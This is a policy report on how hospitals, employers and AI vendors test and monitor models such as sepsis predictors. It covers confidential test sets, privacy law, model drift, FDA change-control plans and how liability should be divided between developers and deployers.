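These proofs protect only the developer. The developer has to run the model to produce the proof, so it sees the hospital's records. In *Multi-institution encrypted medical imaging AI validation without data sharing*, Soin, Bhatu and colleagues investigate a method that protects both sides by having the hospital and the developer carry out the calculation together on encrypted data.

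A cryptographic proof also shows only that the developer calculated the score honestly. In the example of the two imaginary hospitals with identical records and different outcomes, the vendor could prove that 80% of the model's alerts were right on Hospital North's patients. Hospital South could verify that proof, even though only 20% of the alerts would be right on its own wards. The proof also wouldn't reveal that a tenth of the labels were wrong. South and colleagues acknowledge that such a certificate is "only as useful as the evaluation itself".

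### Keeping the test cases out of training

A model can do well on cases it was trained on by memorising them. The example clause's pass mark, 152 of 200 septic patients, was meant to exclude models that catch only 70%. But if a 70% model has memorised 50 of those patients, it will catch all 50 and, on average, 105 of the other 150, for a total of 155, which is enough to pass.

Test records can end up in training data without anyone cheating. A support team may store them in a log that another team later uses for training. Trask and colleagues cite a study by Xu and others that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of 31 language models. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) point out in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that contracts and rules against logging have long kept test questions confidential. But the evaluator can't easily check whether a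 log still exists, so it has to trust the developer to follow those rules.

Whatever arrangement the parties choose, the contract should cover:

- **Retention.** It should say which copies the vendor may keep and when it must delete them. "Copies" should include logs, the model's outputs and anything the vendor has calculated from the records.
- **Reuse.** The vendor should not use the test cases to train the model, adjust it or choose between versions. If the hospital later releases some of them for training, it should never use those patients to test that vendor's models again.
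- **Publication.** The hospital should be free to share the result with regulators and other hospitals, even if it is bad. If the vendor quotes the result, it should also state the setting, the number of cases and the version of the model.
- **The vendor's secrets.** The hospital should promise not to copy the model or try to reconstruct its weights.

The parties should agree on publication before they see the result. In MedPerf, a hospital can decline to upload its scores, and a developer may be able to decide whether other people see its model's results. If both tend to keep poor results private, the published results will make models look better than they are.

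Karargyris and colleagues say that agreements to share hospital data often take several months or more. MedPerf is meant to shorten this process by using standard terms, which could also help a district hospital that has no specialist lawyer.

### Privacy law

The US health privacy law, HIPAA, lets a hospital use its own records for quality assessment without each patient's permission. This should normally cover testing a model the hospital might use. If the vendor handles identifiable records for the hospital, the two must sign an agreement that limits what the vendor can do with those records.

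HIPAA doesn't apply to records that no longer identify anyone, so a vendor could reuse them freely unless the contract forbids it. One accepted way to de-identify records involves removing every date except the year. A sepsis test depends on the order of events, so the hospital would convert the times into hours since admission before removing the dates.

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives health data extra protection. A vendor that tests a model purely on the hospital's instructions can work under the hospital's legal basis, but it needs a written contract and must delete or return the records at the end. If the vendor also uses the records to improve its product, it is pursuing its own purpose and needs its own legal basis.

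The 2026 amendments to the AI Act help only with checks for bias and don't create a general right to use patients' records for accuracy tests. A larger change is due in March 2029, when most of the European Health Data Space's rules on reusing health data begin to apply. In this public version of the third-party arrangement, approved applicants will be able to test algorithms on health records inside a secure environment and take out only anonymous results.

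HIPAA doesn't cover the employment records a hospital holds as an employer, and the United States has no general federal privacy law for job applicants, though California's privacy law protects them. The GDPR does cover applicants, and EU countries can add their own employment rules. Consent is a weak legal basis because applicants may not feel free to refuse.

A test of a hiring tool also has to link people's applications to their later performance at work. The linked records can identify someone even without a name, which is a good reason to run the test inside the employer's own systems.

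### Registries and assurance laboratories

*How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (Chow, Lee and Wu, 2025) describes three shared institutions that could spare each hospital from arranging all this alone.

- The American College of Radiology had recently launched Assess-AI, a registry meant to monitor how imaging AI performs across the United States.
- The UK's Royal College of Radiologists was running a voluntary registry that recorded where hospitals used AI, but not how well it worked.
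- The health AI coalition CHAI was proposing a network of assurance laboratories to evaluate models.

A registry of results would let a small hospital see how a model performs at similar hospitals. But it collects most of its evidence after hospitals start using a model, so it helps later buyers more than the first ones. Hospitals also have to supply the staff time, and the 16 radiologists Chow and colleagues interviewed named a lack of resources as one of their biggest difficulties.

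A laboratory could test a model before anyone buys it. Critics of CHAI's plan, including Republican members of Congress in 2024, objected that large technology companies and hospital systems would help judge their smaller competitors.

The fees could favour large companies too. If a test costs €50,000, a vendor with 200 customers pays €250 per customer, while a vendor with five customers pays €10,000 for each. A laboratory that depends on vendors' fees also has a reason not to upset them. Charging hospitals would avoid that conflict but exclude the poorest hospitals, so public money or a levy based on vendors' sales would be fairer.

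Even an independent laboratory would need a source of records, and large teaching hospitals are best able to supply them. A model could then receive a certificate without anyone having tested it on patients like those at a district hospital.

### Should the vendor pay for the hospital's test data?

Labelling cases takes a lot of clinicians' time. At 15 minutes per patient, reviewing the records of 200 patients alone takes 50 hours. Chow and colleagues recommend considering compensation for hospitals that put significant effort into gathering performance data for a vendor. Karargyris and colleagues say that a hospital may bear more of the risk of sharing data than the developer and get less of the benefit.

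Who pays should depend on what the vendor gets. If the test only helps the hospital decide whether to buy, the hospital benefits directly and can reasonably pay for its own staff time. If the vendor keeps the cases to improve a product it sells to others, it is getting training data and should pay for the data.

The payment should be the same whether the model passes or fails. A discount that applies only if the hospital buys the model would give the hospital a reason to be lenient with doubtful cases. HIPAA generally bars a hospital from selling identifiable records without patients' permission. The ban doesn't cover de-identified records, but patients may still object to their sale. A hospital that doesn't want to sell data could instead ask for free use of the improved model, which it would have to test on different patients.

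## How long does the evidence last once the model or the setting changes?

A test result describes one version of a model in one setting. It can become unreliable when the developer changes the model or something changes at the hospital, and nobody can predict how long it will stay reliable. The sepsis model's result might no longer hold the day after an update, or it might hold for three years on wards where little changes.

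### Who can see each change

| Change | Example | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| New version | The vendor retrains the sepsis model | Developer |
| Same model, different delivery | New safety filter or default settings | Developer |
| Replacement under the same name | Requests for an old model go to a newer one | Developer, and any deployer that reads the notices |
| Retirement | The old version stops working | Both |
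| New patients | The hospital opens a surgical ward | Deployer |
| New equipment or workflow | The laboratory replaces its analyser | Deployer, though the staff in charge of the model may not hear of it |
| New disease | COVID-19 | Neither, until cases appear |

When the developer changes the model, testing takes less work than when the setting changes, because the hospital's old cases still resemble its patients. The hospital can run the new version on the cases from the first acceptance test, and it needs to check the diagnosis only where the old and new versions disagree. If they disagree about 40 of 1,000 patients, they are equally right or wrong about the other 960, so reviewing the 40 records shows which version makes fewer mistakes. At 15 minutes each, that takes ten hours. This works only if the vendor hasn't trained the new version on the test cases.

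After a change at the hospital, the old cases may describe patients, equipment or routines it no longer has. The hospital then needs new cases, which may take months to collect if it is small.

### The same audit a year later

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, repeated one audit over 13 months to see whether its results still held. Language models from five developers acted as a venture capital fund. Each model read a start-up's pitch and a short profile of its founder, then decided whether to invest and how much. The pitch stayed the same within each comparison, while the founder's name and university varied. The names signalled gender and one of six origins. The universities were either elite (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua) or less prestigious, in the same three countries.

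Each model judged each of 216 founder profiles 25 times per pitch. The three rounds, in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, totaled 248,400 calls. Four models took part in the first round.

| Model audited in September 2025 | What happened to it | Notice promised | Notice given |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | Still available in October 2026, with shutdown set for January 2027 | 6 months | 3 months |
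| Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash | Shut down in June 2026 | None | 3.5 months |
| Mistral Large | Retired in May 2026 | 6 months | 3 months |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, hosted by Together AI | Withdrawn from the access route used in the audit in May 2026 | 2 to 3 weeks | Unclear |

One bias, in favor of founders from elite universities, persisted. These founders got more money in all 16 runs of the original pitch. When six models judged six different pitches, the advantage was statistically clear in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch, and the three exceptions all came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

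The size of the bias did change. Facchini measured it as the gap between the two groups' average amounts, divided by the standard deviation of the amounts. GPT-4.1 was called by the same dated name with an identical prompt, but the elite advantage fell from 0.47 to 0.37 in a year, or from about €17,000 to €13,000. An advantage for founders with French names disappeared. Five weeks later, the elite advantage was 0.38, so the model was fairly steady over that shorter period.

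DeepSeek's newer model was more biased towards elite founders than the older one in which start-ups it funded, but less biased in how much it gave them. The gap between elite and other founders in the share of start-ups funded grew from 7 to 33 percentage points, while the gap in the amounts given to funded start-ups shrank from about €30,400 to €9,400. An auditor who measured only the amounts would have concluded that the bias had mostly gone.

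A buyer could therefore still have relied a year later on 2025 evidence about whether these models favoured elite graduates, but not on evidence about how much they did so or at which stage of the decision. For this reason, Facchini suggests auditing a developer's successive models as a group. That would show which biases recur, but an employer would still need to test the model it uses.

### What the developers promised

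Facchini also read the public documents and terms of the five developers and Together AI. Their stated notice periods for models in general release ranged from none to six months. Facchini could compare promised notice with actual notice in only two cases, OpenAI and Mistral, and both companies gave half of what they had promised. OpenAI's policy allows a shorter period for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI didn't give a reason.

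None of the contracts guaranteed that a particular model would stay the same, and all of them let the developer change or discontinue the service. Most of the notice periods were in online documentation, which a developer can edit at any time. For example, Anthropic's promise of 60 days' notice is in its documentation but not its commercial terms.

A fixed version name does not guarantee that the system behind it stays the same. OpenAI states that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can alter the same model's output. Anthropic promises that a named version will stay the same, but the promise does not cover safety filters, routing or default settings. Since 8 October 2026, Google has sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It disclosed this in a changelog, but a customer looking only at the model's answers would not see the change.

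These periods are short compared with how long people rely on an audit. New York City requires employers to commission an independent bias audit of AI hiring tools and lets them rely on the result for up to a year. No developer in the study promised a year's notice.

### What the audit can't show

The study shows that GPT-4.1's answers changed, but not why. The 2025 records don't include the name of the model that answered, and OpenAI's billing history no longer goes back that far. The evidence of change is also weaker than the headline figures suggest. The nine effects Facchini measured changed as a group by more than chance would explain (p = 0.005), but no individual change passed a stricter test that accounted for the study having only 36 founder names.

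The comparison of old and new models has a similar problem. Only OpenAI's two models were run on the same day, so the differences between Google's, DeepSeek's and Mistral's old and new models could reflect a year of other changes. Each 2026 model also had just one repeat. Claude Fable 5.1's elite advantage rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks under an unchanged name, and two runs are too few to tell whether that was a lasting change or ordinary variation.

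Facchini developed the main hypotheses after seeing the first two rounds of data, so those results are a weaker test of them. The documents were public, and a large customer may have negotiated better terms. The audit measured how models treat founders, not whether they pick good investments, so it doesn't directly measure how quickly a model's accuracy changes.

### Changes the FDA approves in advance

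For medical devices, a US manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review before it makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. It can avoid this by getting approval for a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out three parts:

1. A description of each planned change, including whether it will apply everywhere or differ between hospitals.
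2. A protocol for making and testing the changes. It covers the data, the retraining method, the pass marks and how users will hear about an update.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others.

If a new version misses its pass mark and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the manufacturer must record it and not release the change. The FDA's current *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) keeps the three parts. IMDRF (2025), an international forum of device regulators, describes the same structure.

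One of the FDA's examples is software that warns of sudden deterioration in intensive care. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to give fewer false alarms while keeping sensitivity within a set margin. If the retrained model meets both targets, the manufacturer can release it without another review. If the model also turns out to predict deterioration before it begins, the manufacturer can't advertise that ability without a new submission, because the plan didn't cover it. Changes under a plan must also stay within the device's intended use, so a vendor couldn't use one to extend a sepsis model from intensive care to general wards.

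A plan helps a hospital because the manufacturer has to set the pass marks before it sees the results. But a new version can pass on the manufacturer's test data and still do worse at one hospital. Retraining can also shift the model's scores, so that the hospital's old cut-off catches fewer patients. The hospital still has to check how well the new version performs on its own patients and whether the old cut-off still works.

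The FDA recommends that the labelling tell users about the plan, the changes made so far and the device's current performance. It also lists questions for manufacturers to consider, such as whether users will see the version number with each output, whether they can decline an update and whether the manufacturer can restore an earlier version. These are only questions in non-binding guidance, so a hospital that wants a guarantee on any of these points has to get it in the contract.

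Plans also cover only products the FDA reviews, which excludes many hospital models. The agency's broader guidance on managing AI devices over their lifetime has been a draft since January 2025. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finalising it is a priority for fiscal 2027. FDA (2026) was still asking in August how to monitor devices that use generative AI once they are sold.

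### Repeating the test at each hospital

*All models are local* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) argues that each hospital should test a model before using it and at regular intervals afterwards, instead of treating a study at another site as the final test. The hospital would start with its own past records, then run the model silently on current patients and adjust it if necessary.

They mainly argue that a model can't be expected to work equally well everywhere if its inputs reflect how a hospital works, such as when staff order a blood test. If a model for predicting readmissions did equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, they would want to know how that was possible. A hospital also can't safely rely on a study from a similar hospital, because there is no validated measure of similarity.

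*Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models*, a 2025 review of AI for heart scans, reports growing calls to test models at each site and check them regularly afterward.

Youssef and colleagues go further and suggest that outside studies may not be necessary, which seems doubtful for a small hospital. At a hospital with 50 septic patients a year, a retest with a 3% false alarm rate would detect a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70% only 43% of the time. Results from other hospitals would help it interpret a borderline result in any one year.

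Re-evaluating the model mostly takes staff time. The model flags about 285 of the hospital's 2,500 ward patients each year, and reviewing their records at 15 minutes each takes 71 hours, not counting the time needed to look for missed cases. Ten such models would take about 40% of a full-time job. Chow and colleagues report that several international radiology societies recommend re-evaluating AI at least once a year, but they also cite a 2022 survey in which 58% of 185 respondents were not comparing the AI's diagnoses with the radiologist's.

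### Monitoring without the correct answers

Between tests, a hospital can monitor the model's output for changes without knowing which patients had sepsis. Chow and colleagues describe statistical process control, a method from manufacturing in which users set limits for normal variation and investigate anything outside them. A simple version for the sepsis model works as follows.

1. Use the silent trial to find the normal share of patients flagged, here 11.4%.
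2. Multiply by the number of patients a month. With 200 patients, the hospital expects 22.8 alerts.
3. Calculate the standard deviation, √(200 × 0.114 × 0.886) = 4.5.
4. Set limits three standard deviations either side of the expected number, at about 9.3 and 36.3.
5. Count the flagged patients each month. If there are 9 or fewer, or 37 or more, look for a cause, starting with updates and new equipment.

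Narrower limits notice changes sooner but cause more false alarms.

| | Three standard deviations | Two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers that trigger an investigation | 9 or fewer, 37 or more | 13 or fewer, 32 or more |
| Chance of a false alarm in a month | 0.3% | 4.5% |
| Chance of at least one in a year | 3% | 42% |
| Chance of noticing within a month if the share flagged rises to 20% | 73% | 94% |

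These figures assume that patients are independent and that there are no seasonal effects. A bad flu season could push the count over the limit even if the model is working properly.

The method can't detect a change in what the same readings mean, so its charts would be identical for North and South, the imaginary hospitals with identical records. The hospital therefore also has to check patients' final diagnoses. It should find that about three of a month's 23 flagged patients had sepsis. Missed cases are much harder to find, because a random sample of 100 unflagged patients includes, on average, fewer than one with sepsis.

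In some uses, no one ever learns the correct answer. An employer, for example, doesn't find out how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. It could learn something by interviewing a few low-ranked applicants chosen at random, but if it hires only people the model ranks highly, it can't tell from its records whom the model wrongly rejected.

### When a useful alert looks like a false one

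Acting on a prediction can also change the outcome that the hospital later uses to judge it. Among 1,000 ward patients, the sepsis model flags 16 of the 20 who would develop sepsis and 98 who would not. Suppose nurses respond quickly and early antibiotics prevent organ damage in eight of those 16. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, those eight patients never had sepsis.

| | Silent trial | Live use |
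|---|---|---|
| Patients recorded with sepsis | 20 | 12 |
| Of these, flagged by the model | 16 | 8 |
| Measured sensitivity | 80% | 67% |
| Share of alerts that look right | 14% | 7% |

The model hasn't changed, and it has spared eight patients from serious illness. But it would now probably fail the acceptance test in the example clause, which required it to catch 76% of cases and be right in at least 12% of its alerts. If the vendor retrained it on these records, the new version might learn that such patients are at low risk and stop flagging them. The 1997 pneumonia model made a similar mistake about patients with asthma.

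The error can also go the other way if the alerts lead staff to record more mild cases.

A silent trial avoids the problem because nobody acts on the scores. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* recommends one as an intermediate step for models that will influence care. The options are worse once the model is live. The hospital could withhold alerts for a random group of patients, but that is hard to justify if staff believe the alerts save lives. A better option is to introduce the model on different wards at different times and compare patients' outcomes, but the hospital has to plan this before the first ward starts.

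### Terms for a model that will change

The example clause for the sepsis model ended with the hospital's duty to report new equipment. It could continue with these items.

8. The vendor does not change the version that passed the test, or its settings and filters, without the hospital's consent. It may make urgent security fixes, but must report them within one working day.
9. Every score carries an identifier for the version and settings that produced it. The hospital keeps these identifiers in its logs.
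10. The vendor gives 60 days' notice of a new version and 12 months' notice before it retires an old one. With each notice, it supplies test results for both versions and lets the hospital run them side by side.
11. The hospital may retest the model after a new version, a change of monitors or laboratory methods, a change in the patients or the definition of sepsis, or a monthly alert count outside the agreed limits. It may also do so once a year without giving a reason.
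12. If a new version fails, the hospital may keep the old one until its retirement date. If the version in use fails, or the vendor breaks item 8 or 10, the hospital may leave without penalty, recover any fees paid in advance and take its logs with it.

Each retest should follow the same rules on pass marks and repeated attempts as the first acceptance test. For a live model, the parties also need a measure that treatment doesn't distort. They could compare the old and new versions' scores on records from before the model went live.

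The notice period should depend on how long a retest takes. In 60 days, the hospital can run a new version on old cases, but it will see only about eight new patients with sepsis. Retiring the model requires longer notice because the hospital may have to find another product, negotiate for it and run a silent trial.

A vendor can't safely promise more stability than it gets from its own suppliers. If its product depends on another company's language model and that company gives only three months' notice, the vendor risks breaking a 12-month promise. It could instead build on a model with downloadable weights and run it on its own computers. Facchini notes that whoever holds the weights decides when the model changes. The vendor would have to maintain the model itself, and the hospital would still have to watch for changes on its wards.

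## How should the duties be divided?

The vendor of a sepsis model can't measure how often it fails on a hospital's wards, and the hospital can't find out why it fails. People disagree about who should therefore have to show that the model works there. Some would put the main duty on the developer and some on the deployer. Others would divide it according to what each party controls, or have an independent body certify the model.

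### The case for the developer

The developer chose the training data, knows the poor test results as well as the good ones, and is the only party that can change the weights. Norhashim's *AI Governance Roundtable #1* reports a discussion of this argument for developer responsibility among people from industry, government and universities in Southeast Asia, who asked whether a developer is more like a supplier of raw materials or a maker of components. A steel mill isn't usually responsible for a badly designed car, but a brake manufacturer is responsible for faulty brakes. On this view, a developer's responsibility grows with the number of design choices it makes and the amount it alone knows about the flaws. A sepsis model is more like brakes than steel, because its developer chose the inputs, the patients and the definition of sepsis.

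A developer can also fix a fault once for every deployer. If Epic had fixed the antibiotic leak in its first sepsis model, the correction could have reached hundreds of hospitals.

One objection to making the developer answer for every setting is that it has no cases from the buyer's wards. It might then sell only to hospitals like those it had already tested. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, adds that if only developers had duties, deployers might use AI recklessly and justify this by saying that somebody had certified it. Someone at the roundtable also compared developers to universities, which educate their graduates but don't answer for what they do later. That comparison suits a general-purpose model better than a sepsis model, which has only one use. Google's charitable arm funded the roundtable, and Google is itself a developer.

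### The case for the deployer

The deployer chooses the use, has access to the cases and often owes a duty of care to the people affected. Chow and colleagues asked the 16 radiologists in their study who should be responsible for monitoring AI. Most thought vendors and hospitals should share the job, but several thought the hospital should do most of it. One said vendors shouldn't be left to "mark their own homework".

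These interviews are limited evidence because they included no vendors and dealt with monitoring rather than with proof, before purchase, that a model works. Ten of the radiologists were not yet monitoring any AI, mostly because their projects were at an early stage.

Hospitals also struggle to find the resources for the job. One radiologist had done the work unpaid, and another said the vendor had suggested no way to monitor its product or report problems with it. In *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, Brown (2023) writes that small companies building on other people's AI may also lack the power, access or skill to deal with every risk. If the law gives such a company the whole duty, it may fill in a form without testing anything.

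### Duties that follow control

Teichmann would assign each duty by asking who controls the relevant part of the system, who can foresee the harm, who benefits and who can act. A hospital can validate a diagnostic tool on its own patients, which a model maker can't do for every customer, but only the maker can correct a fault in the weights.

*Governing Mental-State Inference* (Horiuchi, 2026) gives the best reason for dividing the duty: evidence about a model and validation for a particular use answer different questions, so neither can replace the other. The paper is about systems that infer people's mental states, such as a score that labels a job applicant emotionally unstable. For example, a developer might show that its model gives the same person similar scores from different pieces of writing. An employer would still not know whether people with low scores do the job badly. If the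 employer found that they do, it would still not know whether the scores depend on the writing task it set.

Under Horiuchi's scheme, the maker of a general-purpose model records the model's conditions and limits. The application's builder defines what the output should measure, and the deployer validates it for the actual use. Parties that share control must write down who supplies each piece of evidence. The model maker doesn't have to validate every use, but its duties grow if it markets or supports a particular use, knows of a specific deployment, or controls an important safeguard.

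Dividing duties by control is difficult because Teichmann's four principles can conflict. Suppose a sepsis model fails because a hospital's new monitors read temperatures slightly high. The hospital controls the monitors, but only the vendor knows how sensitive the model is to temperature. Both benefit from the model, and either could fix the problem. The principles don't settle whether the hospital or the vendor should have looked for it.

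Each party may also assume that another will act. Brown cites interviews with 27 AI practitioners who consistently accepted that harms occur but thought dealing with them was somebody else's job. Horiuchi's written record would help by showing which evidence nobody had agreed to supply, but he tested his scheme only on imaginary cases. Teichmann expects civil liability to reinforce the duties, but he relies partly on the withdrawn AI Liability Directive.

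### The case for an independent certifier

An auditor or consultancy can test a model for many buyers at once, and it has less reason than the vendor to hide a bad result. Brown notes that such a company can also agree by contract to manage some of the risks. He cites a British government study in which companies working on connected and automated vehicles wanted certificates or quality marks to show their customers.

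However, a certifier without cases from general wards knows no more about those wards than the vendor does. Horiuchi argues that outside review can't make up for missing evidence or take over the primary responsibility.

Brown also gives a warning from the electronics industry. In 2021 Brazilian police found that companies had been taking gold illegally from indigenous land, and some of it may have ended up in phones and games consoles, even though the electronics companies had codes of conduct for suppliers and audit processes. An AI certificate could fail similarly if the certifier reads the vendor's documents but never sees the model's results on the buyer's cases.

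### Who can avoid the loss most cheaply?

Economists and lawyers often settle such disputes by placing the loss on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi made this test famous in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Whoever bears the loss then has a reason to prevent it whenever prevention costs less than the harm.

Suppose a vendor can remove a leak from its model for €200,000, while 400 hospitals would each spend €5,000 to work around it, or €2 million in total. The vendor should then bear the loss. But if one hospital has unusual monitors, its staff can probably check them far more cheaply than the vendor can.

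The test gives no single answer when both parties need to take care. Suppose a model's mistakes do €100,000 of harm a year at one hospital. The vendor can reduce that harm by spending €10,000 to improve how the model handles missing readings, and the hospital can reduce it by spending €15,000 to evaluate the model locally and choose its own cut-off.

| Who acts | Spending on care | Remaining harm | Total cost |
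|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | €0 | €100,000 | €100,000 |
| Vendor only | €10,000 | €60,000 | €70,000 |
| Hospital only | €15,000 | €55,000 | €70,000 |
| Both | €25,000 | €20,000 | €45,000 |

If the vendor has to pay for all the harm, the hospital has no financial reason to test, and if the hospital has to pay for it all, the vendor has no reason to act. The total is €70,000 in both cases.

A better rule makes the vendor pay for harm unless the hospital skipped its test. The hospital spends €15,000 on the test because it would otherwise have to pay for much greater harm. The vendor then pays for any remaining harm, so it spends €10,000 to reduce that harm from €55,000 to €20,000. This rule works only if a court can tell whether the hospital ran a proper test.

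Splitting the harm equally would also work with these figures, but not if the test cost €25,000. The test would still be worth doing, because it prevents €40,000 of harm once the vendor has acted, but the hospital would get only €20,000 of that benefit, which is less than the test would cost.

### When a weak rule makes a product less safe

In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) use a mathematical model to show that a safety rule aimed at one party can be worse than no rule.

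1. A regulator sets a minimum level of safety for the developer of a general-purpose model, for a specialist company that adapts it, or for both.
2. The two companies agree how to split the revenue.
3. The developer builds the model and chooses how safe to make it.
4. The specialist adapts the model and can make it safer still.
5. The product earns revenue in proportion to its final safety.

In the paper's example, each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so doubling the added safety quadruples the cost. If the companies split the revenue equally, the formulas give these results.

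| Minimum safety | Safety the developer provides | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 for the developer only | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A minimum of 0.49 for the specialist alone lowers the product's safety to 0.49, from the 0.50 it would reach without the minimum. The developer can stop spending on safety because the specialist must supply the full 0.49 or leave the market, and the specialist stays for almost no profit. With these figures, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 for the specialist alone lowers safety to that minimum. A minimum of 0.6 would raise safety, but the developer would contribute so little to it that the specialist's profit would fall to zero.

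Laufer and colleagues proved that some weak rule for the specialist will backfire however the companies split the revenue, provided each gets a share. They also solved 49,686 versions of a model that includes performance as well as safety, and found that such rules could still backfire.

Required minimum safety levels for both companies can make both better off, because they make the specialist's promise to add more safety believable. Without them, the specialist would save money by breaking that promise once the developer had done its part.

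Unlike the specialist, a hospital with a sealed sepsis model can't improve the model. So if the hospital may use only models that meet a minimum safety standard, the vendor has to meet that standard or lose the sale. A rule aimed at the hospital would then also affect the vendor, provided the hospital can measure whether the model meets the standard.

In practice, hospitals can partly make up for a weak model with local tests and extra checks by nurses, so the problem could return. If the law required testing from every hospital but nothing from vendors, a vendor might stop looking for leaks because its customers had to look anyway. The paper doesn't show how often this happens in real markets. It assumes that buyers pay more for safety and that the regulator can measure it.

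### When the expert can check the answer

Making the developer pay for harm can leave the deployer careless. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models an expert, such as a doctor, who chooses between a safe treatment and a risky operation and can ask an AI for advice. Sometimes the AI hallucinates, and its advice is then no better than a coin toss. The developer can pay to make hallucinations rarer, but the doctor can't see whether it has done so. The doctor can pay to check the advice, though checks miss some hallucinations.

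The figures in the paper's numerical illustration can be used to calculate what the doctor does when the AI recommends the operation. The operation is worth 4 to the doctor, but in 30% of cases it would do 20 of harm to the patient and lose the doctor 4 in reputation. A check reduces the doctor's payoff by 0.2 and catches 80% of hallucinations.

- **The doctor pays for the harm.** The doctor ignores the advice if the AI is free of hallucinations less than 14% of the time, checks it if the figure is between 14% and 89%, and follows it without checking above that.
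- **The developer pays for the harm.** The doctor always follows the advice and never checks.

The first rule makes the doctor as careful as they should be, but the developer then spends nothing on reliability, because the doctor can't see an improvement and so won't pay more for it. The second rule gives the developer a reason to improve the AI but gives the doctor no reason to check it.

The better rule depends on how good the technology already is. With the figures De Chiara and colleagues use, making the doctor pay gives a higher total profit, after compensation for the harm, if existing AI is free of hallucinations between about 14% and 65% of the time. Above that range, making the developer pay is better. They therefore expect the best rule to change as AI improves.

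They also consider making the developer pay only if the doctor checked, which resembles the rule that worked in the sepsis example. In their model, this leads to too much checking, because the doctor checks partly to shift the loss to the developer. Sharing the loss is a compromise, since a larger share for the doctor means more checking but less investment by the developer. Better checking can also backfire, because a developer may spend less on reliability when doctors catch more of its mistakes.

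The most useful result for buyers is that the conflict disappears if everyone can see how reliable the AI is. Holding the doctor liable then leads both sides to the best choices, because the doctor will pay more for a better product. This is a strong argument for making vendors disclose test results. But a hospital would need to see the model's accuracy on its own wards, which results from elsewhere can't show.

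The paper assumes a single developer and two parties that can afford to pay for any harm, and it uses no data from real hospitals. It is about checking individual answers, not testing a model before purchase.

### One shared study or 400 local ones

Suppose 400 hospitals want to use the same sepsis model. If each runs its own $50,000 study, the total is $20 million. If they share one $2 million study and each adds a $10,000 local check, the total is $6 million.

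Like the pooled studies of employment tests, the shared study gives each hospital a better starting estimate than its own small study would. The question is what the smaller local check would miss.

Suppose a shared $50,000 study covers 200 patients with sepsis, and each hospital's own $10,000 check covers 40. The study finds that the model catches 80% of cases. Each hospital investigates further if the model catches 27 or fewer of its 40.

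| Share of cases the model really catches at the hospital | Chance that the check leads to an investigation |
|---|---|
| 80% | 4% |
| 70% | 42% |
| 60% | 87% |
| 50% | 99% |

The check is good at finding a large failure, but more often than not it would miss a drop to 70%. A study of 200 cases that required the model to catch at least 152, as in the example clause, would detect that drop over 95% of the time.

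If the model catches only 70% of cases at 20 of the 400 hospitals, the cheaper scheme would miss about 12 of those hospitals, while full local studies would miss about one. The full studies would find about 11 more failing hospitals for an extra $14 million, or roughly $1.3 million each. At a failing hospital with 50 sepsis cases a year, the model would miss five more cases annually. Whether finding one such hospital is worth $1.3 million depends on how many of those patients come to serious harm and how long the hospital would use the model.

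Spending more only where failure is likely would probably be better. If the shared study showed that the model does worse where laboratories are slow, 40 hospitals with slow laboratories could run full studies while the rest ran the small check. The total would be $7.6 million. This would still miss failures whose cause nobody in the shared study had noticed. The cheaper scheme would also miss much more if the local check covered only the inputs and not the patients' diagnoses, because the check then couldn't distinguish North from South.

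Somebody has to organise the shared study, and each hospital would prefer to let the others pay for it. Some radiologists interviewed by Chow and colleagues suggested using the UK's regional imaging networks, which could buy AI jointly and build sets of test cases for regular use. Another warned that regional decisions may not suit a particular hospital.

### A large bank, a rural clinic and an untested use

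When a large bank buys a model that predicts loan defaults, it makes sense for the bank to prove that the model works on its borrowers, because it has skilled staff and hundreds of thousands of past loans with known outcomes. The developer would need the bank's data to prove this, and an outside certificate would add little to the bank's own test. The bank still needs to know how the developer built the model, but it can bargain for that information. Participants at the Singapore roundtable heard that banks were already negotiating specific terms with developers because regulators hold banks directly liable for failures.

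A rural clinic buys software that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs. It sees 200 patients with diabetes a year, of whom ten have disease that needs treatment. Even if the software catches all ten in a year, the clinic can be 95% confident only that it catches more than 74% of such cases. If the clinic alone had to show that the software works, it would therefore either be unable to use the software or have to approve it on weak evidence.

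The developer could test the software at other small clinics that use the same camera, and a regional network could combine their results. The clinic could confirm that its photographs are good enough, record what specialists later find and report mistakes. But if no other clinic uses its camera, neither the developer nor a certifier has relevant evidence, and somebody has to pay for a special test.

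An insurer might use a general-purpose language model to read claims and flag likely fraud, a use the model's developer never tested. If the developer had to validate every use its customers think of, it would probably forbid most of them. A general certificate for the model wouldn't cover fraud detection. The insurer chose the purpose and has old claims to test the model on, so it should bear the main duty. Under Horiuchi's approach, the developer would owe more if it had advertised the model for detecting fraud.

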